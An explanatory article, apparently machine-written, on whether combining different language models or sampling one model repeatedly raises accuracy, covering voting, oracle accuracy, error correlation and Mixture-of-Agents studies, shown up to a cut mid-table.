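# Combining different AI models or sampling one model repeatedly: how independent errors raise accuracy

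## Two ways to get several answers, and how the results are counted

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage word by word, and most current AI assistants run on one. A common way to reduce the mistakes these models make is to collect several answers to the same question and combine them, for instance by taking the most frequent one. The answers can come from different models, or from one model that answers the question several times with some randomness. Either way, the gain in accuracy depends on how often the answers are wrong on the same questions, and there is no gain if they always are.

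Researchers disagree about whether it is better to combine different models or sample one model repeatedly. Some think only different models make errors independent enough to cancel out. Others would use the same effort to sample the strongest available model repeatedly, because adding weaker models makes the combined answer less accurate. A third group expects little improvement from either method, since models trained on much of the same text tend to get the same questions wrong.

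### How one model gives different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the next set. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

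A single different word can change the final answer, because everything the model writes afterward depends on it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two random samples, the same model accounted for the second stop, by different routes, and reached the correct answer of 25.

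Repeated sampling means asking one model the same question several times at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues drew 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. A recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical.

Much of the useful variety seems to come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 models with downloadable weights and told them to answer first and explain afterwards. Two of the models reasoned first anyway. For those two, taking the most common of 30 answers added 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points to the accuracy of a single answer. For the other eleven, the change was between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only two models reasoned first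 and they were also the most accurate of the 13.

### What changes when the model changes

A different-model ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose answers a system combines. Models with different architectures (internal network designs) usually come from different developers, who chose different training data and training methods. Crediting the ensemble's gains to differences in architecture, as papers often do, is therefore nearly always too specific.

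*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) is a typical case. Its best same-model ensemble, one Llama model with three different prompts, scored 87.2%, while a five-member "cross-architecture" ensemble scored 91.9%. The candidates included Llama models from Meta and Qwen models from Alibaba, which differ in everything about how they were made. The five-member ensemble also had more votes and was the best one found in a search over combinations. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares five models on 500 calculation problems. Its discussion attributes their distinct errors to both architecture and training, but a few lines later treats those errors as evidence for architectural diversity.

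To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train two designs on the same data with the same recipe. Outsiders can seldom check how much two commercial models differ, because developers often omit the data recipe and architecture from their technical reports for commercial reasons (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). The evidence on ensembles is therefore about whole models and doesn't show which of their differences matter.

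### Counting right answers

The same measures apply whether the answers come from three models or from one model sampled three times. In the table below, X, Y and Z each answer five questions.

| Question | Correct answer | X | Y | Z | Majority vote | At least one right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 (right) | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 (right) | yes |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 (right) | yes |
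| 4 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 40 (wrong) | yes |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 (wrong) | no |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

A majority vote takes the most common answer. Here it scores 60%, no better than X or Z alone. It gets question 4 wrong, although Z is right, because X and Y made the same mistake. Strictly, this rule is a plurality vote, since the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. If three of ten answers are correct and the seven wrong ones all differ, the correct answer wins. Some researchers use a stricter count. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) scores a vote as right only when more than half of the members are right.

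Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one collected answer is right, 80% in the table. It is named after an imaginary judge who always recognises a right answer when there is one. For k samples of a single model, it is usually called pass@k. The remaining 20% is the all-wrong rate, β. The oracle gain is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the best single answerer, here 20 points. A real system has no answer key, so it needs a selector, meaning any rule that picks an answer without knowing which is right. The vote is the simplest selector, and no selector can exceed oracle accuracy.

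Error correlation measures how strongly being wrong in one answer goes with being wrong in another. For a pair of answerers, count the questions that both get right (a), that only the first gets right (b), that only the second gets right (c) and that both get wrong (d). The correlation is

(ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)).

The correlation is 1 when the two models always fail together and 0 when one model's failure carries no information about the other's. For X and Y the counts are 2, 1, 0 and 2, which gives 0.67. The correlation is 0.17 for X and Z and −0.17 for Y and Z. Adding Y to X leaves oracle accuracy at 60%, while adding Z, whose failures are less correlated with X's, raises it to 80%. Five questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. *The ORCA Benchmark* reports correlations between about 0.38 and 0.65 for pairs of models over its 500 problems.

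With three answerers, the vote and the oracle depend on joint failures in different ways. Let D be the share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share that all three answerers get wrong. The sum of the three pairs' joint failures counts a question once if exactly two answerers miss it and three times if all three do. The vote's accuracy under the strict count is therefore 1 − 3D + 2F, an identity that Kim uses to explain gains from voting. In the table, D is 4/15 and F is 1/5, so the formula again gives 60%. The oracle's accuracy is 1 − F.

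Majority-vote accuracy and oracle accuracy both rise quickly when errors are independent. Suppose three independent answerers are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. At least one is right with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, so oracle accuracy is 99.2%. In general, oracle accuracy with N independent answerers of accuracy p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the three always failed together, both accuracies would stay at 80%.

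Samples from one model are independent on any given question, since the model produces each without seeing the others, but they can still fail together across a whole test. Suppose a model always gets the same four questions in five right and always gets the fifth wrong. Its accuracy, vote accuracy and oracle accuracy are all 80%, however many samples it produces. A model with an 80% chance on every question would reach the 89.6% vote accuracy and 99.2% oracle accuracy above. Fortuna and Bertalanič express this difference as a correlation, which is the variance of the success probability across questions divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is average accuracy. The correlation is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, and the models they measured are closer to 1.

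Raising the temperature lowers this correlation but does not necessarily make the vote more accurate. For one small Qwen model, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased pass@30, but the vote's accuracy did not change because the additional variety consisted of scattered wrong answers.

Similar oracle gains from the two methods are not always comparable. *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of programming tasks from combinatorics, reports that 60.5% of 2,329 tasks were solved by at least one of eleven models, 11.25 points more than the best single model solved. On a subset of 497 tasks, five samples from one mid-ranking model raised its score from 37.0% to 46.9%, a gain of 9.9 points. The second experiment used fewer tasks and started from a much lower score, so the similar gains do not show that five samples can replace eleven models.

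### Earlier work

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If that probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of neural networks that estimate numbers, and called the disagreement among the members "ambiguity". As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) states their result, the squared error of the average output equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity. The error of the average output therefore never exceeds the members' average error, though it can exceed the best member's. In 2022 Wang and colleagues applied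 majority voting to samples from a single language model and named the method self-consistency. Using forty samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also combined PaLM with an early GPT-3 model by voting, and the combination scored only 36.6%. This was a poor test of ensembles, because each model contributed one greedy answer, which made every disagreement a tie, and the GPT-3 model alone scored 14.6%.

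### Three sources of error

Right-or-wrong counts show that errors coincide but not why. Numerical estimates are more informative, because each one misses by a measurable amount in one direction or the other. Suppose that m equally good models each give n sampled estimates of some quantity, and write the error of sample j from model i as

e_ij = c + u_i + v_ij.

Here c is the error that all the models share, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong figure. u_i is the error specific to model i and present in all its samples, and v_ij is the random error in a single sample. u_i averages to zero over models and v_ij over samples, and the three terms are uncorrelated with each other.

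Now average all mn estimates. The shared error c stays as it was. The model errors turn into a mean of m independent terms and the sampling errors into a mean of mn independent terms, and averaging k independent terms of equal variance divides the variance by k. Since the parts are uncorrelated, their squares add without cross terms:

expected squared error = s² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where s² is the average square of c over the questions, τ² the variance of the model errors and σ² the variance of the sampling noise.

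The number of samples, n, appears only in the last term. With s² = 1, τ² = 1 and σ² = 2, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 4. Ten samples from one model reduce it to 2.2 and a hundred to 2.02, but more samples can't bring it below 2. One sample from each of ten models gives 1.3. If the total number of calls, mn, is fixed, the noise term is the same however the calls are divided among models. So as long as the models are equally good, spreading the calls over more of them never increases the expected error.

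Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in people. *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts Vul and Pashler's finding that the average of two guesses by one person was more accurate than a single guess, and that the benefit grew when the guesses were three weeks apart. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos. They used the formula's two special cases, many people guessing once each and one person guessing many times. Setting the two errors equal shows that averaging endless guesses by one person is as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. After removing the effect of learning, they estimated this number at 1.46 to 1.57 for players with at least five guesses, since the variance of personal bias (τ²) was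 about twice that of noise (σ²).

Language models appear to have even less noise to average away, at least on one kind of task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough orders of magnitude. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for samples of one model and 0.591 for different models. Under the formula's assumptions, about 59% of the error variance is therefore shared across models, 32% is specific to each model and 9% is noise. The split is rough, because the models were not equally good, and all of them were small or mid-sized with extended reasoning switched off. In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread among samples but changed the error of ten averaged answers by about 1% at most.

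A vote over discrete answers does not follow this sum exactly. A model's preferred answer is the one it gives most often over many samples, and the counterpart to u_i is a preferred answer that is wrong. In that case, more votes from the same model only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Those who favour different models think τ² matters most, since only a larger m reduces it. Those who favour repeated samples of one strong model emphasise σ², which ten samples of that model reduce as much as ten different models would. They also dispute the assumption that the models are equally good. If two models of unequal quality are sampled until the noise is negligible, and their own errors have variances τ₁² and τ₂², averaging them leaves (τ₁² + τ₂²)/4 on top of the shared error. This improves on the first model alone only if τ₂² is less than three times τ₁². On the third view, s² outweighs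 the other terms, and neither more models nor more samples can reduce it.

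## The case for different models: more samples cannot correct a model's settled mistakes

Supporters of combining different models point to questions where the answer a model gives most often is wrong. More samples from that model cannot correct the mistake, but another model may usually give a different answer, and its votes can overturn the wrong one.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and a second wrong answer 10%. The table gives the results of a vote that breaks ties at random.

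| Samples | Vote is right | Vote returns the preferred wrong answer | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 57.5% | 92.2% |
| 100 | about 14% | about 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | about 0.04% | about 99.96% | over 99.9% |

With five samples, the right answer has a 31.7% chance of getting at least three votes. It also has a 14.4% chance of tying for first place with two votes, and it wins half of those ties, so its overall chance of winning is 38.9%. With 100 samples, the wrong answer leads by ten votes on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is about nine votes, so the right answer still wins about one time in seven. With 1,000 samples, the right answer almost never wins, even though about 400 of the samples are right.

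Voting favors the most common answer equally, whether it is right or wrong. If the right answer had a 50% share and the wrong one 40%, voting would raise accuracy from 50% to 57.5% with five samples and to about 86% with 100.

Suppose a second model also gives the right answer 40% of the time, but gives a different wrong answer 50% of the time. In an even mix of samples from the two models, the right answer still appears 40% of the time, and no wrong answer can appear more than 30% of the time. A vote over many samples from the mix will almost always pick the right answer, although a vote over either model's samples alone would pick the wrong one. If both models preferred the same wrong answer and had the same percentages, mixing them would change nothing.

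### Where the vote converges

The general result follows from the law of large numbers, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contains a short proof. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing that answer. The chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one therefore approaches 1 if the right answer is likelier, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if the two are equally likely.

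As more samples are drawn, the vote's accuracy over a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share the "modal ceiling", after the mode, or most common value. Oracle accuracy has a higher limit because it counts every question for which at least one sample is right, so it can keep rising until it includes every question the model has any chance of getting right. More samples can therefore widen the gap between how often the model produces a right answer and how often the vote selects one.

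Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study voting at this limit in *Best-of-∞*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of eleven downloadable models and used the share of each answer to estimate the limit. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for school students, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 74.4% with a single answer and 90.0% in the limit. Voting over this model's samples clearly helps on this test, but it cannot raise the model's score above 90.0%.

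Most questions need far fewer samples than the worked example. The number required grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, and in the example that gap is only 0.1. Komiyama and colleagues' system takes advantage of this by sampling only until the evidence that the leading answer is the preferred one passes a threshold. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, an average of about ten samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed 100.

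### Weighting several models

To combine models, Komiyama and colleagues give each model i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one. For every vote, the system picks a model at random according to the weights and asks it for one answer. If model i gives answer j with probability p_ij, the vote converges on the answer with the largest value of

w₁p₁ⱼ + w₂p₂ⱼ + … + w_K p_Kj.

When the system draws only one answer, the most accurate model should get all the weight, because the accuracy of a mix is then the weighted average of its members' accuracies. With many votes, a weaker model can raise accuracy if adding its votes corrects the stronger model's majority answer on more questions than it spoils.

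Finding the best weights is a geometric problem. On a given question, the right answer wins if its weighted share of the vote exceeds that of every wrong answer. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the weights, so the weights that make the right answer win form a region with flat sides. The best weights lie where the most regions overlap. Komiyama and colleagues find these weights with a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that here has one yes-or-no variable per question. A range of weights usually does equally well, and the researchers choose the point furthest from the edges of that range because vote shares fluctuate when the number of samples is finite.

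On AIME 2025, pairing GPT-OSS-20B with NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 93.3%, although Nemotron-Nano-9B alone reaches only 73.3% in the limit. Pairing GPT-OSS-20B with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, whose own limit is 83.3%, also reached 93.3%. This second pair gained on problem 30, where the right answer is 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave 240 in only 14 of 85 attempts and gave 188 most often. Phi-4 gave 240 in 48 of 160 attempts, more often than any other answer. With 70% of the weight on GPT-OSS-20B and 30% on Phi-4, 240 wins with about 21% of the vote.

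The same counts show how a second model can fail to help. On problem 15, where the right answer is 735, both models gave 147 most often, and neither produced 735 in a combined 245 attempts. On problem 14, their most common wrong answers differed, but each model was right only about 3% of the time, and the pair still got the question wrong.

The gain from 90.0% to 93.3% is a single problem out of 30. Voting among GPT-OSS-20B's own answers had already added 15.6 points over a single answer, in the limit of many samples. Komiyama and colleagues also used the right answers to optimise the weights, so 93.3% is the best result that any weights could achieve on these problems. A fairer test applied weights from the 2024 examination to the 2025 problems. Of the 165 possible trios of the eleven models, 106 matched or beat their best member and 59 did worse. The theory shows that a good mix can exceed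 the limit of a single model, but finding such a mix in advance is harder.

### How often the preferred answer is wrong

The argument matters because small models prefer a wrong answer on most hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 64 times at temperature 0.7. Voting over the 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna had formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and fixed the thresholds before analysing the other 151, where the figures were 60.3% and 65.6%.

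Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting lowered accuracy on most hard questions, but the losses were smaller than the gains. When a model's most common answer is wrong, the right answer has less than half of the votes, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. When the most common answer is right, it may have little more than a quarter of the votes if there are four options, and voting can then raise accuracy by almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

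A system could avoid the losses by not voting on the questions where voting hurts, but agreement among the samples was a poor way to identify them. On questions where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried a rule that stops after eight samples if enough of them agree and otherwise votes over 64, but it was no more accurate than always voting.

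These are small models without extended reasoning, and Llama's single-answer accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but could not evaluate them on paid online services within a small budget. The size of the effect in stronger models is therefore uncertain, though the analysis below found an effect in the same direction on hard questions for two smaller versions of GPT-4.1.

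*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models, each of which gave 16 responses to the same 150 questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval, 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, no method of choosing among the responses could have found the right answer. The system needed another source of answers, though these figures do not show whether a different model would have supplied the right one.

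### Why wrong answers agree

When a vote is wrong, many of the samples often agree on the same wrong answer. The simplest explanation is that the model has a fixed preference, meaning it gives each possible answer with a fixed probability and a wrong answer is the most likely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement this explains.

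Their data consist of runs, each a batch of 32 or 50 samples on one question. They set aside a run whose vote was wrong, so that it can't influence its own prediction, and use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong votes divide among the wrong answers. They then simulate many batches of independent votes with those probabilities, keep the batches whose vote is also wrong, and average the winning answer's share of the votes. Dividing this average by the share in the real runs gives a ratio they call φ. If the fixed preference predicts that the winning wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and it really gets 60%, φ is 1. If it gets 80%, φ is 0.75, and the samples agree more than the fixed preference can explain.

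| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family (three sizes) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models (Qwen and Gemma) | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a fixed preference explains essentially all of the agreement. The values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from only a few runs, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues reproduced the excess in simulations where the true value was 1. For GPT-4.1, some of the agreement remains unexplained, especially on AIME.

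The GPT-4.1 and open-weight results came from different sampling procedures, so any difference between them could reflect the model family or the way the models were sampled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues sampled the open-weight models themselves, using one fixed procedure and a temperature of 0.7. The GPT-4.1 runs came from Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which 53 people in a graduate course each wrote their own prompts. The released files for those runs do not record the temperature.

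The sampling procedure seems the likelier cause. Samples drawn with the same prompt and settings are independent, so φ should be close to 1 for any model. A lower value suggests that the probabilities changed between runs, as they would if different people's prompts favoured different wrong answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the preference vary from run to run in their simulation, which then produced more than enough agreement to account for the AIME results. They also paired runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same question and found that the most common answer differed in 40% of pairs on GPQA Diamond and 82% on AIME. The paired runs came from different batches, which may also have differed in other ways.

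This weakens the case for different models in one respect, because a mistake may be settled for one prompt but not another, and rewording a question is cheaper than adding a model. But the analysis's results by question difficulty support Bahuguna's finding. Voting lowered accuracy by 9 points on questions that GPT-4.1-nano got right about 13% of the time, and by 5 points on the hardest fifth of questions for GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning.

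Rewording does not always help, even with much stronger models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four sets of financial problems, with three variants of each question for every kind of change, such as paraphrasing, translation or reordering the options. The models gave wrong answers in only 8.7% of cases, but 60% of those errors scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. Of these consistent errors, 77.7% (about 47% of all errors) were identical in every variant. Methods such as ModelSwitch would also miss errors of this kind, because they use a second model only when the first one's samples disagree.

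A second model helps with such a question only if it does not make the same mistake. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made consistent errors on 159 of their shared items, 3.54 times as many as independent errors would produce. In a much smaller comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on six of them. Despite this overlap, models' settled mistakes differ often enough for a second model to be useful.

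### Estimating weights and prices from images

In numerical estimates, a consistent bias corresponds to a wrong preferred answer. It is the model-specific term in the earlier error formula. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AAMAS conference on software agents, compared the two sources of variety on this kind of task. Three models that accept images, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, estimated the weight of people, the weight of small objects and the price of Amazon products, using 100 images for each.

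For the two weight tasks, they queried each model 15 times per image at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, for a total of 225 calls per image across the models. For prices, they queried each model once, at temperature 0. They combined the estimates by taking the median, which outliers affect less than the mean. In one example, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini underestimated a person's weight while Llama overestimated it, and the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate.

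The median of the three models at temperature 0 beat 68% of the individual estimates on average. Using all the temperatures instead made no statistically significant difference. Sampling one model repeatedly reduced its average relative error only slightly and cost more. Combining the three models gave the lowest error averaged across the tasks.

In their abstract, Talebirad and colleagues call the combination of models "the most effective strategy, outperforming any single model". Their introduction makes a weaker claim, that the combination's estimates are generally "comparable to superior" to those from repeated sampling. The detailed results support the weaker claim, since individual models sometimes had a lower error than the combination. No single model was consistently best, so the advantage of combining them was that a user did not have to know in advance which one to trust. The combination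 beat 68% of individual estimates, but that is a modest standard because those estimates include the weakest model's.

The experiment gave repeated sampling little chance to do well. The prompts told the models to output only a number, and a ten-token limit left no room for reasoning, which seems to produce much of the useful variety among samples. The description of the settings lists no run at temperature 0 for the two weight tasks, although the results include one. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the finding that temperature adds almost nothing may not hold for models that reason at length before they estimate.

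## The case for one strong model: weaker members cost more than their diversity brings

Researchers who prefer to sample one strong model repeatedly accept that different models make different mistakes. But they argue that the other available models are usually less accurate, and that a vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's.

Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of questions, two weaker models are each right on 70%, and all their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two of the three are right.

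| Models that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| The strong model and the first weaker one | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189 |
| The strong model and the second weaker one | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189 |
| Only the two weaker models | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 |
| Vote is right | 0.868 |

Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two weaker models that are each right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone. The weaker models correct the strong model on 4.9% of questions (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7), but they outvote its correct answer on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3).

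To find the break-even point, let the strong model have accuracy p and the weaker two accuracy q. Voting gains (1 − p)q² and loses p(1 − q)², and the two are equal when

q/(1 − q) = √(p/(1 − p)).

The odds of a weaker model being right must therefore equal the square root of the strong model's odds. If the strong model is 90% accurate, its odds are 9 to 1, so the weaker models need odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. They need about 81% accuracy if the strong model is 95% accurate, and about 91% if it is 99% accurate.

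Weaker models must be more accurate to be worth including when their errors are correlated. If the two weaker models are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 15.6% of questions, compared with 6.3% if their errors were independent, and the vote's accuracy drops from 90% to 82.5%.

Giving the strong model a heavier vote prevents the loss but brings no gain. For independent voters choosing between two options, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right. In the first example, the weights are 2.20 for the strong model and 0.85 for each weaker one. The two weaker models' weights add up to only 1.69, so the weighted vote always gives the strong model's answer.

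Weaker models do less harm to a vote when questions have many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers. If the system uses the strong model's answer whenever all three differ, the vote in the first example is more than 90% accurate as long as the weaker models give the same wrong answer less than about 60% of the time when both are wrong.

Three samples from the strong model are each 90% accurate, so no weaker member lowers the vote's accuracy. Their majority vote would be 97.2% accurate if their errors were independent and 90% accurate if they always failed together. Samples from real models are closer to the second case, so avoiding weak members is a more certain benefit than adding samples.

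### Every group of three

In a July 2026 audit, Kim took every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 real models and counted how often a vote among the three beat the best of them. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Test | Models | Groups of three | Vote beat the best member | Same, best member chosen on other questions | Average gain (points) |
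|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 4,060 | 404 (9.95%) | 16.15% | −3.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 22 | 1,540 | 72 (4.68%) | 12.81% | −2.7 |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 1,140 | 7 (0.61%) | 3.42% | −7.1 |

The fifth column accounts for a user having to pick the best model in advance. Kim chose the best member on a random half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, averaging over 20 splits. The vote wins more often this way because the best member on one half is not always the best on the other, but it still loses or ties in most groups.

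The gain for a group of three follows from the earlier formula for the vote's accuracy, 1 − 3D + 2F, where D is the average rate at which a pair is wrong together and F the rate at which all three are wrong. Subtracting the best member's accuracy, B, gives

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

In the 90–70–70 example, the pairs fail together on 3%, 3% and 9% of questions, so D is 5%, and F is 0.9%. The gain is 1 − 0.9 − 0.15 + 0.018 = −0.032, the same loss of 3.2 points. The formula adds 2F because 3D counts each question that all three models miss three times, and it should count only once. For a given D, the vote is therefore more accurate when the joint failures fall on the same few questions.

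The gain also equals the share of questions on which the other two members correct the best one, minus the share on which they outvote it when it is right. Kim found that they outvoted a correct best member on average 2.7 times as often as they corrected a wrong one on MMLU-Pro, 3.3 times as often on TruthfulQA and 3.9 times as often on MuSiQue. Combined with the average gains, these ratios mean that a typical MMLU-Pro vote corrected the best member on about 2% of questions and overruled its correct answer on about 6%.

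Kim's count includes some groups that nobody would choose. The MMLU-Pro models ranged in accuracy from 49.4% to 85.4%, and the count gives a group of very unequal models the same weight as a well-matched one. Choosing members for their diversity can favor weaker models, because one of the diversity scores Kim examined rose almost exactly in line with the members' average error rate.

Unequal accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. If errors are independent, a vote among the best model and two weaker ones beats the best model alone whenever the product of the weaker models' odds of being correct exceeds the best model's odds. By Kim's listed accuracies, roughly two thirds of the MMLU-Pro groups meet this condition, yet the vote beat the best model in only a tenth of them. Shared errors must account for most of the shortfall, so the audit is at least as much evidence that models share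 errors as evidence against including weak members.

The audit has two limitations. Kim's strict count marks a question wrong when only one member is right, even if all three answers differ and a sensible tie-break would have picked the best member's answer. Each model also gave only one answer per question, so the audit compares voting with a single answer from the best model, not with repeated samples from it.

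### Combining drafts instead of votes

A vote only works when answers can match exactly, which rules out essays, advice and most other long text. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative in which several models each write a draft, and an aggregator, also a language model, reads all the drafts and writes a new answer. The process can run in layers, with every model in one layer reading all the drafts from the layer before. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Using only openly available models, the system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

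In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the improvement came from using different models. Their variant, Self-MoA, keeps the aggregator and its instructions but takes every draft from the best single model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they compared one draft from each of six models with six drafts from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six. Both setups used the same aggregator and two layers. The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA scored 65.7%.

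WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, the next best model 43.9% and the weakest 25.4%, so five of the mixture's six drafts came from models at least nine points worse than WizardLM. The result shows that poor drafts lower a mixture's score, but it is a weak test of whether diversity helps.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three small specialist models: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for programming and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. They tried 13 ways of dividing six drafts among the models and compared each with six drafts from the best specialist for the test.

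| Accuracy (%) | MMLU-redux (knowledge) | CRUX (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist, one answer | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Self-MoA, general model as aggregator | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| Self-MoA, specialist as aggregator | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

On CRUX and MATH, none of the 13 mixtures was as accurate as a single answer from the specialist. This is the same dilution shown in the earlier arithmetic, and it happened even though the aggregator could read every draft in full.

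Self-MoA's own advantage is smaller than the 3.8% average improvement that Li and colleagues report across the three tests. That figure is the difference between the last row (63.8%) and the mixture with the best average (60.0%), but the last row used a specialist as aggregator, while all the mixtures used the general model. With the general model aggregating in both cases, the difference is 2.7 points. On MATH, Self-MoA with the specialist aggregating scored only 0.2 points higher than the specialist's single answer, though the model's limited input length meant it combined only three shorter drafts.

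To separate quality from diversity, Li and colleagues analysed about 70 combinations of models and temperatures for each test. They measured quality, q, as the average accuracy of the six drafts' models, and diversity, d, with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. They then fitted the equation

score = αq + βd + γ,

after rescaling q and d so that one unit of each is one standard deviation.

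| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.76 |

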